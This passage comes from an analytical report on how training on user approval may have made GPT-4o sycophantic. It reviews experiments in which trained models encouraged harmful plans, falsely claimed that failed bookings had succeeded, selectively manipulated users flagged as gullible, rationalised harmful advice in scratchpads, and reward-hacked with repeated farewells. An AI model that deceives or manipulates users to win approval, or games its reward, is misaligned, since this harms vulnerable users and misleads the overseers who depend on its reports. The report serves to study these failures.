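With β = 0.1, the value Williams and colleagues used, and, for simplicity, z₀ = 0 and both λs equal to 1, every answer has r = 0 and a loss of 0.5 before training. If an answer becomes ten times as likely, its loss falls to about 0.44 if it had a thumbs-up and rises to about 0.56 if it had a thumbs-down. The calculation doesn't use a second answer to the same request. A developer can also raise λ₁ or λ₂ when one kind of feedback is much rarer than the other, as *SLIME* (2026) explains.

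Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO at every model size they tried, as judged by GPT-4. They got their labels by splitting ordinary comparisons, treating each preferred answer as desirable and each rejected one as undesirable, an assumption they called naive. The result shows that the algorithm works without pairs, but the test did not use thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from a real product.

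### Four kinds of conversation

Williams and colleagues built four settings, which they divided into 28 sub-environments, such as gambling or hotel reservations. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to generate about 128,000 different starting prompts for these settings. In the main experiments, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight Meta model that had already undergone safety training.

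| Setting | Sub-environments | Starting prompts | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | 76,800 | Support for something harmful the user wants to do | To encourage it |
| Booking help | 4 | 12,800 | No mention of an error | To hide the error or claim success |
| Advice on risky acts | 8 | 25,600 | A good mood, which follows if the user goes ahead | To play down the risks |
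| Political questions | 4 | 12,800 | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree emphatically, even with extreme views |

In therapy talk, the user describes a temptation or a bad habit, and the chatbot gives a single reply. The topics include anger, drinking, eating, gambling, impulsive decisions, theft and violence. Before each message, the chatbot receives notes about the user's history and character, like those a memory feature would supply. Before training, Llama almost always replied responsibly. After training, it supported the user's harmful plan without mentioning the consequences, and some replies included practical advice for carrying out the plan.

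GPT-4o-mini judged how harmful these replies were. On the worst topics, the share of harmful replies to users who wanted encouragement reached 100%. On milder topics, such as overeating and overspending, the judge often counted encouragement as harmful only if it was told that the user was gullible. The researchers estimate that without this information, the measured rate could not have gone much above 85%, even for a model that always encouraged the user.

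In the booking conversations, the researchers made the booking tool fail every time and hid the failure from the user. The untrained model typically acknowledged a technical problem, but the trained model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, the trained model questioned whether the user should make the trip at all, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. Carroll's general explanation, given in the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, is that training on human feedback rewards whatever produces positive feedback, and deceiving the user is sometimes the easiest way to get it.

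In the third setting, users are unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling or skipping their medication. After the chatbot's first reply, GPT-4o-mini estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the simulation randomly decides whether they do, using that probability. Users who go ahead report enjoying it and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot can therefore earn approval by talking users into the risky behavior, and training greatly increased the share who went ahead. Llama gave some problematic advice in this setting even before training.

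Political questions came from simulated liberals, conservatives, socialists and members of the alt-right. Their messages look neutral but reveal the user's politics. Llama was already quite sycophantic on these questions, and training made it more so, to the point of endorsing political violence. Most of this agreement was not dangerous in itself, and only one of the four ideologies led to especially problematic answers.

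These changes appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The model writes answers with some randomness, and training can only reinforce the ones that come up. Llama's earlier safety training made the most rewarded answers rare at the start, but the speed of the change shows they still came up often enough for KTO to reinforce them.

### Which of these GPT-4o was reported to do

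The results fall into three groups, and they match the events of April 2025 to very different degrees.

GPT-4o became known for flattery, the behaviour this experiment tests least directly. None of the four settings has the chatbot assess a business plan or a poem, and none of the main measures counts praise. Flattery does appear in the published examples, usually to support something else. In one, the model calls a user an amazing chef and then approves of his plan to take drugs. These examples make it likely that training on approval can teach flattery, but they don't show how much.

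The closest match between the simulated-feedback results and GPT-4o's behaviour is the validation of harmful beliefs and plans. This is the main result in therapy talk and political questions, and OpenAI said that GPT-4o had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The therapy-talk topics included anger, impulsive decisions and eating, and were chosen months before users reported similar replies from GPT-4o.

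The manipulation and deception in these experiments go beyond what people reported about GPT-4o. OpenAI's two posts describe no false claims of completed tasks and no attempts to steer users away from a request the model could not fulfil. The third setting is a partial exception, since talking a hesitant person into a risk resembles urging impulsive actions. But GPT-4o's users mostly complained that it endorsed ideas they already had. The booking result shows that approval can reward dishonesty as well as agreement, but it does little to explain the April update.

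### When only 2% of users reward harm

In the experiments so far, every user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues thought this particularly unrealistic for therapy talk, since many struggling people would rate a hard truth above encouragement, so they divided the therapy-talk users into two groups. Harmful tactics could win positive feedback from "gameable" users, whose notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users preferred sound advice, and their notes described them as independent.

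The team then reduced the share of gameable users, down to 2%. The model still learned to encourage harmful plans with these users, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. In one demonstration, the same man confesses twice to losing his temper with his staff and wife. When the notes describe him as independent, the model takes his remorse seriously and offers to help him find the causes. It blames his staff and family and tells him to be more dominant when the notes describe him as gullible.

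The rate of harm towards gameable users hardly depended on how rare they were. The team's online post, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, suggests that the effect depends on the number of gameable examples, not their share. A model can learn about a rare kind of user in the same way it learns facts about a city that makes up a tiny part of its training data. If that is right, a very large product is at more risk than a small one, because 2% of a hundred million users is two million people.

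The result depends, however, on the model being able to tell the users apart. Suppose that validating a bad plan gains a points of approval from a gameable user and loses b points from anyone else, and that p is the probability, given everything the model has read, that this user is gameable. Validation pays on average when

p · a > (1 − p) · b

If a and b are equal, p has to exceed one half. When half of users are gameable, any clue more common among them than among the rest is enough. When only 2% are, the odds that a user is gameable start at 1 to 49, so the clue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. Notes that call someone gullible easily pass that threshold in this experiment, because the researchers wrote them to separate the two groups.

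Four follow-up experiments changed the clue that distinguished gameable users from others. The first removed the notes, but the user's message made the difference fairly clear, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In the second, the messages differed only subtly, and the model struggled with one message but had no trouble with two. In the third, the opening messages were identical, so only the second message could reveal the difference. The model then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. In the fourth, the only clue in the notes was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, and the model learned to use that too.

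All four used populations in which half the users were gameable. Nobody has shown that the model would find a 2% minority from subtle clues, which by the calculation above would be much harder. Williams and colleagues changed the paper's wording accordingly. The 2024 version states that the model "will learn to *selectively target*" the minority, while the peer-reviewed version states that it "can learn" to do so and adds that this partly depends on how easy such users are to identify.

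The targeting also doesn't much resemble GPT-4o's behaviour in April 2025. GPT-4o flattered software developers, journalists and people who were deliberately testing it, and there is no report that it flattered only gullible users. If a small minority of ChatGPT's users had rewarded flattery and the model could identify them, most people should have noticed nothing. The widespread flattery fits better with feedback that favours agreement across many users, or with a model that couldn't identify which users would reward flattery. It also fits with causes unrelated to feedback.

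### How the trained model explains itself

Williams and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before replying would lead a trained model to identify its advice as harmful. They gave the model a "scratchpad" in which to write out its reasoning. They had trained it without a scratchpad, on therapy conversations with 10% gameable users.

The model's written reasoning almost never changed the outcome. It usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. According to the notes in the most extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain that the user would die painfully if he took a particular drug. The model still recommended it, in one case after writing that the doctors were wrong, and in another after misreading the notes and concluding that the doctors were in favour. It advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts, the only time in the whole analysis that the researchers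 saw reasoning change the outcome.

The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning), comparing it to how people build elaborate justifications for what they already want to do. The model rarely expressed openly harmful motives, though in one trace it wrote that it wanted to exploit the user's vulnerabilities. When asked in general terms whether recommending drug use is ever excusable, the same model answered that it never is.

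There are reasons for caution about this finding. The researchers read examples but did not count how often each kind of reasoning occurred. Simpler instructions had produced only shallow reasoning, so they used a prompt that they describe as very extreme. It tells the model to keep asking why it has its goals until it reaches the root of its motivation, which may produce elaborate rationalisations that the model wouldn't otherwise write. The researchers also point out that the text a model writes before answering may not reflect the process that produced the answer.

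This matters less for claim 2 than the change in behaviour does, but it is more relevant to how a company might investigate a sycophantic model. When a tester asks the model to explain its advice, it may give a sincere-sounding argument about the user's wellbeing. It may also give a good answer to a general question about right and wrong.

### Did the researchers build in the result?

The simulated users rewarded harm because the researchers told them to. In the overspending conversations, the instructions for a gameable user say that the user wants the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. For booking help, the instructions say that the user dislikes errors, and for political questions, that the user will prefer answers that fit their ideology. On this view, the experiment shows only that training produces the behaviour the researchers chose to reward.

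The rest of the instructions make the objection even stronger. In therapy talk and advice on risky acts, the rating model is told that the user "hates responses that refuse to engage with them". Safety-trained models often refuse dangerous requests, so this penalises some of Llama's safest answers whatever else the user wants. In booking help, the chatbot itself is told that the user will not know about an error unless the chatbot mentions it, which comes close to describing the deception in advance.

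Williams and colleagues reply that the outcome was not guaranteed, because they started from a safety-trained model and relied on random variation to find the rewarded behaviour. They concede that the feedback does not represent real users in every setting, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it would be. Their main argument is that the feedback only has to be realistic for some users, since the 2% result shows that a small minority is enough. Real people may like validation, judge an answer before its harm appears, or fail to notice what the chatbot did. A few may reward harmful answers on purpose.

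Williams and colleagues also cite evidence from outside their simulation. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found with human participants that training on evaluators' feedback can make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. Williams and colleagues regard this as a conservative estimate of the effects of training on user feedback, because a chatbot usually knows more about its user than about a paid evaluator. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback.

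The outside evidence is fairly weak. Convincing an evaluator of a wrong answer is quite different from flattering a user, and the platforms may have differed from others in many ways, including who used them and how much safety training their models had. The 2% argument is stronger, but it covers only therapy talk with notes that make the minority easy to recognise. It doesn't support the results on risky acts, where the simulation is designed to give users who take the risk a good experience. The 2024 paper calls that setup unrealistic.

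The objection does hold against treating the size of the effect as a forecast. The votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed showed only a weak preference for agreeable answers, while a gameable user in this experiment is explicitly told to want agreement. Williams and colleagues varied how many users rewarded harm, but not how strongly they did so. A useful follow-up would match the simulated users' preference for validation to the level found in real votes and test whether the training still has a dramatic effect.

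The experiment is still informative despite this objection. Claim 2 is about what training does with given feedback, so any test of it has to assume something about the feedback. The mixed populations also provide a good control. One model, trained once with one algorithm, encouraged the users who rewarded encouragement and gave sound advice to those who rewarded sound advice. If KTO had only weakened Llama's safety training, the model should have become worse for everyone. The favourite-colour version is the most convincing because nothing before this training would have led Llama to treat people who like red differently, so the difference must have come from the feedback.

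The experiment gives strong evidence for a conditional version of claim 2, that a safety-trained model can quickly learn harmful validation if users reward it and approval is the only thing the model is trained on. The experiment assumes claim 1, so evidence for it must come from the votes and ratings of real people.

### Other models and other algorithms

Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with three sizes of Gemma 2, Google's family of open-weight models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Problematic behaviour again rose significantly. They tuned the training settings less carefully than for Llama, so they expect the results to understate the possible effect. The Gemma results make it unlikely that the effect is peculiar to Llama, though the Llama and Gemma models all date from 2024 and are probably much smaller than GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published.

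There is less evidence on the choice of algorithm. Before settling on KTO, the team used a version of expert iteration, which fine-tunes the model only on its best-rated conversations. It gave similar results but was slower and less reliable. Williams and colleagues argue that the algorithm shouldn't matter much, because the problem lies in the feedback, and that better optimisers would only make the manipulation more effective. Their argument is plausible when approval is the only reward. But KTO and expert iteration both learn from conversations already sorted by rating, whereas OpenAI described a reward signal inside reinforcement learning. The team also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became too unstable to produce much more harm than with one or two turns.

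A brief search found no independent replication on newer open models or with other algorithms, although the team has published its code. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) later used simulated users to study models that compete for audiences, and reported that misaligned behaviour emerged. However, winning over an audience is a different task from earning a thumbs-up from the person asking for help. Kirk and colleagues' trial with real ratings is a closer comparison, and its much smaller effect is a reason to doubt that ordinary feedback would produce anything as extreme as the therapy-talk results.

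The largest difference from OpenAI's case is that the main experiments had no separate reward for honesty or safety, whereas OpenAI added its thumbs reward to several existing ones. Llama's earlier safety training was the only restraint, and the training loop did not reinforce it. Williams and colleagues also tried mixing safety data into the training and filtering out harmful conversations, but with only partial success.

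## Adding user approval to rewards that restrain the model

Unlike Williams and colleagues, OpenAI used other rewards alongside user feedback, and claim 3 is that the update weakened the one that had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's explanation depends mostly on this claim, because the company did not consider thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a bad signal. It called them "often useful", since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. On this view, the update failed because the rewards were poorly balanced.

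Nobody outside OpenAI can measure that balance, but there is a mathematical account of how a reward raises or lowers the rate of agreement. Meta has also published an experiment in which it added a reward for user approval to a chatbot's other rewards and tested the resulting chatbot with real users.

### How a reward changes the rate of agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the conditions under which training on a reward makes a model agree more with users' mistakes. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They start from the standard objective for this training, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model. For each request x, the training looks for the model π that maximises

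average of r(x, y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y, π₀ is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the starting model's. The constant β sets how strongly training pushes towards reward. This is the opposite of β in DPO and KTO, where a larger value generally keeps the model closer to its starting point.

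This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( β · r(x, y) ) / Z

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β · r), and Z rescales the results so they add up to one. Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows how training tends to shift the probabilities.

Suppose the user has made a mistake, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let p be the share of agreeing answers before training and p′ the share afterwards. Then

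p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) · m₁ / m₀

where m₁ is the average of exp(β · r) among the agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among the corrections. Agreement rises if m₁ is larger and falls if m₀ is larger. When β is small, this reduces to a comparison of ordinary averages, so agreement rises if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than corrections do.

Stronger training gives more weight to answers with unusually high rewards. Suppose, for illustration, that every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while one in ten corrections gets 5 and the rest get 0. The average correction gets 0.5, so weak training increases agreement. At β = 1, however, m₁ is about 2.7 and m₀ about 15.7, and agreement falls sharply. Conversely, a reward that favours corrections on average can still increase agreement if a few flattering answers score extremely well, so a developer who checks only the averages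 could miss the problem.

By the same mathematics, even a weak human preference can have a large effect. Reward models usually learn from comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log-odds that people prefer the first. Chatbot Arena voters picked the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, excluding ties, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.36. If 30% of answers agreed before training and nothing opposed this gap, training would raise the share to 38% at β = 1 and to 94% at β = 10. This estimate is crude because it gives every agreeing answer the same advantage and treats all the voters' choices as if they concerned mistakes. Still, the weak preferences in public votes don't rule out a large effect on GPT-4o, especially since OpenAI has not published how hard it trained the model.

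Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the gap is wider when the person who wrote the request rates the answers, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to like the answer that repeats it. If they are right, ChatGPT's users would favour agreement more strongly in their thumbs ratings than independent annotators do, and adding those ratings to a reward based on annotators' judgements would push the model towards agreement.

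### Do ordinary rewards discourage agreement?

Claim 3 assumes that the primary reward scored sycophantic answers lower than candid ones. OpenAI has not said what that reward measures, so outsiders can't check the assumption, but they can examine reward models that other developers have released.

Shapira and colleagues tested three reward models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The prompts were factual questions to which the user had added a tentative wrong answer, and conversations in which the user challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model was told to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that were accurate. The researchers then compared the average rewards of the two groups.

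The agreeing answers received higher rewards on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. The rewards therefore usually discouraged agreement with mistakes, as OpenAI says its primary reward did, but encouraged it on a large minority of prompts. Some of the higher rewards may reflect style, since instructions to support the user could produce warmer or more confident prose, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment.

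They then checked whether the gap predicts how selecting answers by reward changes sycophancy. Another model wrote several ordinary answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The same reward model had sorted the prompts and picked the answers, which makes this result less impressive. It mainly shows that a gap measured on answers written to specification carries over to ordinary ones. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before, though that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward gap.

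*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports even larger variation between reward models. The test takes questions on which a reward model scores the right answer higher, adds a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, and measures how often the wrong answer then scores higher. On multiple-choice maths, the rate was 86.9% for one small model, DeBERTa, and 25.2% for Skywork-Qwen-8B. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the rate was 51.0% on the maths questions but only 11.7% on another question set. An attempt to remove the bias by altering the models' internals had inconsistent effects. For a reward model from AllenAI, it cut the rate from 50.0% to 36.2% on a test of general knowledge but raised it from 75.6% to 88.7% on maths.

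So the same reward may hold sycophancy in check on some requests and encourage it on others. Anyone who reproduces claim 3 with an open reward model as the primary reward has to measure that model's gap first. These tests also cover only factual questions. They don't show how such rewards score praise for a bad business plan or support for someone who wants to stop their medication, which were closer to the complaints about GPT-4o.

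### Mixing approval with a restraining reward

Shapira and colleagues analyse one reward at a time, but the extension to two is short. Assume that all agreeing answers earn the same reward and all corrections earn the same reward. The formula then becomes

p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) · exp( β · gap )

where the gap is the combined reward for agreement minus the combined reward for correction.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Before training, 30% of answers agree with the user's mistake, and β is 10. The primary reward scores agreement 0.3 lower than correction, and the approval reward scores it 0.5 higher. If approval takes a share w of the total weight and the primary reward keeps the rest, then

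gap = (1 − w) · (−0.3) + w · 0.5 = −0.3 + 0.8w

A developer could also keep the primary reward at its full weight of 1 and add approval with weight w, which makes the gap −0.3 + 0.5w.

| Approval weight w | Gap when approval takes weight from the primary reward | Agreement after training | Gap when approval comes on top | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | 2% | −0.30 | 2% |
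| 0.1 | −0.22 | 4.5% | −0.25 | 3.4% |
| 0.3 | −0.06 | 19% | −0.15 | 9% |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | 54% | −0.05 | 21% |

When approval takes weight from the primary reward, the gap changes sign at w = 0.375, where the two rewards cancel and training leaves agreement at 30%. When approval is added on top of the primary reward, the gap changes sign at w = 0.6, which is the same share of the total weight (0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375). Keeping the primary reward at full weight therefore raises the approval weight needed to change the sign, but doesn't prevent the change. Adding approval on top also increases the total reward, so the model moves further once the sign has changed. With equal weights, agreement reaches 54% if the weights add up to 1 and 76% if each is 1.

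Users could notice a problem well before the sign changes. At w = 0.3, in the version where approval takes weight from the primary reward, training still reduces agreement from 30% to 19%. But users of the previous release, trained on the primary reward alone, had a model that agreed 2% of the time, so for them the new model agrees about nine times as often. The sign change matters more for further training, which reduces agreement at lower values of w and increases it at higher ones.

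Part of the rise would also occur without approval, because the old reward loses weight. If half the weight goes to a reward that doesn't depend on agreement, such as one for neat formatting, the gap shrinks from −0.3 to −0.15 and agreement rises from 2% to 9%. If that reward is added without reducing the old one's weight, agreement stays at 2%. OpenAI has not said whether it reduced other weights when it added the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so its statement that the primary reward lost influence could mean that this reward had less weight, that users' ratings worked against it, or both.

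The formula also helps explain OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial individually. Changes to the gap add up, but equal changes do not raise the rate of agreement equally. If three changes each raise the gap by 0.12, the first moves agreement from 2% to 7%, the second to 19% and the third to 44%. Testers who tried each change alone would see 7% every time and might well accept it. Some of the changes need not involve rewards. A change that makes agreement more common before reinforcement learning starts raises p, and multiplying the starting odds by 3.3 has the same effect here as raising the gap by 0.12. Fresher data, for example, could appear to weaken a reward in this way, though there is no evidence that it did so in April 2025.

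Shapira and colleagues derive a remedy from the same mathematics. The developer subtracts a penalty from every answer that agrees with a false claim, just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement:

penalty = (1/β) · ln( m₁ / m₀ )

With half the weight on approval, the penalty in the example would be 0.1, which would hold agreement at the original 30%. Getting agreement back to 2% would take a penalty of 0.4. The method needs a reliable detector of undeserved agreement, and the researchers warn that training against an imperfect one may teach the model to exploit the detector's errors. They did not test the method, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among several answers.

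### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published match to the structure OpenAI described. In it, Meta researchers added a reward for user approval to a chatbot's existing training for helpfulness and safety.

Users of Meta AI can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The team collected a million examples, over-representing hearts so that they made up 10%, and trained a small Llama model to predict whether an answer would receive one. The helpfulness reward came from expert annotators' comparisons, and the safety reward came from annotated examples of harmful requests and answers.

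The team then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, a much larger open-weight model than the ones Williams and colleagues used. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training moved it towards the one with the highest reward, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version. The baseline gave no weight to predicted hearts, while a "moderate" version added a weight of 0.1 (about 9% of the total) and an "aggressive" version added 0.3 (about 23%).

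This comparison isolates the effect of user approval better than anything OpenAI has published, because the three versions differ only in the weight given to heart reactions. Meta also tested each version on live users, with at least a million prompts per version.

| Measure | Baseline (weight 0) | Moderate (0.1) | Aggressive (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
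| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains in hearts are large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. Users gave a heart to about 1,000 messages per million with the baseline, 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive one. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from under 1% to almost 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person can send many. The evidence for the aggressive version's gain is much stronger.

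Helpfulness fell by 4–5% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, even though the helpfulness reward's weight never changed. This is the best public evidence that adding approval can weaken an existing reward's influence, which is half of claim 3. The loss may be closer to dilution than to direct opposition between what users and annotators wanted. Han and colleagues generally found that hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated, and they attribute the loss to a fixed training budget, in which training for hearts leaves less for everything else.

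Safety did conflict with approval. The model that predicted hearts sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely reward a refusal. Filtering such examples out of its training data hardly helped, so the team left them in and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, which it mostly did. Safety violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version and by no more than that in the aggressive one, though the study gives no margin of error for these figures.

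Unlike in the worked example, each reward had its own set of prompts, so no answer received a combined score. The safety reward scored answers to adversarial requests, the helpfulness reward scored answers to instructions and reasoning problems, and the predicted hearts scored answers to ordinary user messages. If a warm but unhelpful reply to an ordinary message was likely to earn a heart, neither of the other rewards could penalize it, and any restraint had to carry over from what the model learned on other prompts. OpenAI has not said whether its rewards scored the same answers.

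Before training on predicted hearts, the team tested the predictions on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts. Han and colleagues suggest that a developer could therefore use the score, alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety, to block releases that users would like less.

The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts had a stronger link to retention. When a new user's rate of giving hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active one to two weeks later were 8% higher. The same difference in the thumbs-up rate went with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. These figures are adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but they are still correlations. Someone who likes chatbots may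 both press hearts and come back. The study reports no retention figures for the three trained versions, so it doesn't show that optimising for hearts keeps people using the product.

### Did Meta's model become sycophantic?

Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so their results don't show whether the trained versions were more likely to agree with false claims, praise weak work or endorse harmful plans. The safety figures don't show this either, because the safety training and test prompts were meant to draw out plainly harmful answers. A model could refuse all of those requests and still tell a user that leaving their job to sell a worthless product is a brilliant idea.

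The tone of the answers did change. A sentiment classifier rated them as more positive, and they read as more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Their length barely changed, although changes in length are a common side effect of this kind of training. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. When a user expressed thanks, for instance, the baseline wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while a higher-scoring answer wished them a blessed day "filled with joy, love, and positivity".

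Warmth of this kind resembles part of what people disliked about GPT-4o, but it isn't the same as agreement. One of the answers that scored highest for predicted hearts is effusive but contradicts the user, telling them to leave the "thug life" behind and choose a path of redemption. But the team also found that predicted hearts were poor at separating factual answers from false ones, so this reward would have done little to train the model to correct a mistake. Sycophancy could have risen, fallen or stayed the same in these models.

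The clearest failure was that the trained models learned to say goodbye. People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version overused phrases such as "bye, sending love!", and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

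Meta's team spotted the farewells because they were strange and easy to count. They considered the moderate version a reasonable balance because it scored much better on predicted hearts with little loss of helpfulness. It used "bye" nearly three times as often as before, but they did not see it say goodbye over and over. A rise in flattery would have been harder to see, especially for a team that regarded a more positive tone as part of the improvement.

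*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in a live product, reports similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users often rated the final answer but not the clarifying questions before it, so a model that predicted their ratings favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, and the developers describe the result as a reproduction of ChatGPT's sycophancy. That seems too strong, because their examples of flattery, "thank you" and "have a good night", are ordinary courtesies.

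More importantly for OpenAI's case, the developers also found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict reactions from the kind of conversation instead of the quality of the answer. Comparisons between two answers avoid this weakness of single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped training directly on these signals and kept them only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers.

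Han and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result on the same question. They took public comparisons from Anthropic, kept one answer from each pair, labelled it good or bad, and trained a reward model on these single labels. It was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than a model trained on full pairs. But the labels did not depend on who chose to press a feedback button or why, so the result shows that single labels can work when they are free of the biases found in real products.

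### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues started with user approval as the only reward, and their models learned to encourage harmful plans. They then tested two ways to prevent this while still training on user feedback.

The first was to mix safety data into every round of training. They used HH-RLHF and another public dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and treated each preferred answer as a thumbs-up and each rejected one as a thumbs-down. In therapy talk, this did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. PKU-SafeRLHF helped barely more than HH-RLHF.

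This result is weaker evidence against claim 3 than it first appears. The safety data had three times as many examples as the approval signal and still failed to restrain the model, but it consisted of other people's requests and other models' answers. It taught the model how to respond to those requests and did not lower the score of a harmful reply to a simulated user with a gambling problem. The model could therefore satisfy both kinds of training by behaving well on the safety requests and badly with the simulated users. HH-RLHF may also be especially poor at restraining validation, because its raters somewhat favoured agreeable answers.

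The second method was to filter out, before training, any conversation that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful. The researchers tried four variants: a general instruction to identify harm, a written set of principles, a harm score from 1 to 5 with everything above 2 removed, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no variant was clearly best, and combining the more successful features did not produce a better filter.

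In therapy talk and political questions, the conversations the judge accepted were much less harmful than the model's typical output. The model still learned to behave harmfully, apparently from borderline cases among them. The reward formula may explain this, because a filter removes the worst answers without changing how the rest are ranked. Among the answers that pass, those that go furthest towards what the user wants still earn the most approval. Training on them can shift the model's whole range of answers in the same direction.

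The failure was different in booking help, where the model trained without a filter often claimed that a failed booking had succeeded. Filtering stopped the lies, but the model then learned to talk users out of the trip, which avoided any mention of the error and was harder for the judge to recognise as harmful. The judge could see that the booking had failed, and it had been told that the user could not see this and that hiding errors was an example of deception. The researchers were surprised that filtering didn't work here.

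These trials probably exaggerate how hard it is to restrain the model. Williams and colleagues set up the simulated feedback to favour harmful answers, and they still ranked the remaining conversations by approval alone. They did not test a graded reward that deducted points from each answer for undeserved validation, which would be a stronger restraint than either method.

### Can a main reward hold sycophancy in check?

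A primary reward can in principle keep sycophancy down after user approval is added, if it has enough weight and scores sycophantic answers lower than candid ones on the same requests where approval scores them higher. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored sycophantic answers lower on most of their factual prompts, but scored agreement higher on the remaining 30–40%. A typical primary reward would therefore probably restrain sycophancy only in part, which would fit Altman's complaint that GPT-4o was already too sycophantic before the April update.

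The restraint also seems fragile. It depends on the size of both gaps, and either can change when a developer alters the feedback, the mixture of requests or the model, so a weight that was safe for one version may not be safe for the next. Meta found a workable weight by trying several and reading the results, which is only possible for a behaviour that somebody is looking for. The booking trials also show that a restraint aimed at one form of bad behaviour can leave a subtler form as the best way to earn approval.

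This makes claim 3 a plausible account of GPT-4o, but no published experiment appears to have tested it directly. Meta added approval to other rewards without measuring sycophancy, and Williams and colleagues measured harmful validation without a competing reward. A direct test would need an open model and a primary reward shown to score sycophantic answers lower. Researchers would add a user-approval reward that scores the same answers, train one version of the model at each of several approval weights, and measure sycophancy in every version. Meta needed 256 high-end processors for one to two days to train each 70-billion-parameter version, but an 8-billion-parameter model would need far less computing.

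Such an experiment should include a second series of runs in which a reward unrelated to agreement replaces approval at the same weights. If sycophancy rose equally in both series, dilution of the primary reward would be enough to explain the rise, without any special effect from user approval. A larger rise with approval would support OpenAI's account. If sycophancy barely changed in either series until approval dominated the total reward, claim 3 would look doubtful unless OpenAI had given thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a very large weight.

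## Measuring what the model learned

An experiment that trains one model at several approval weights needs to measure whether the versions differ in sycophancy. This is hard because sycophancy covers several behaviours, and a model can learn one without the others. The choice of test is also relevant to claim 5, that OpenAI's pre-release checks missed the problem.

### Four behaviours and a test for each

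Sycophancy is easiest to measure when the model gives way on facts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy emerges during training, uses a test called SycEval, in which the model answers a question with a known answer and the user then pushes back. The study focuses on "regressive sycophancy", or how often the model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one. A model can't abandon a correct answer it never gave, so *SPINE* (2026), a test with longer conversations, counts giving way as sycophancy only if the model first stated the correct position.

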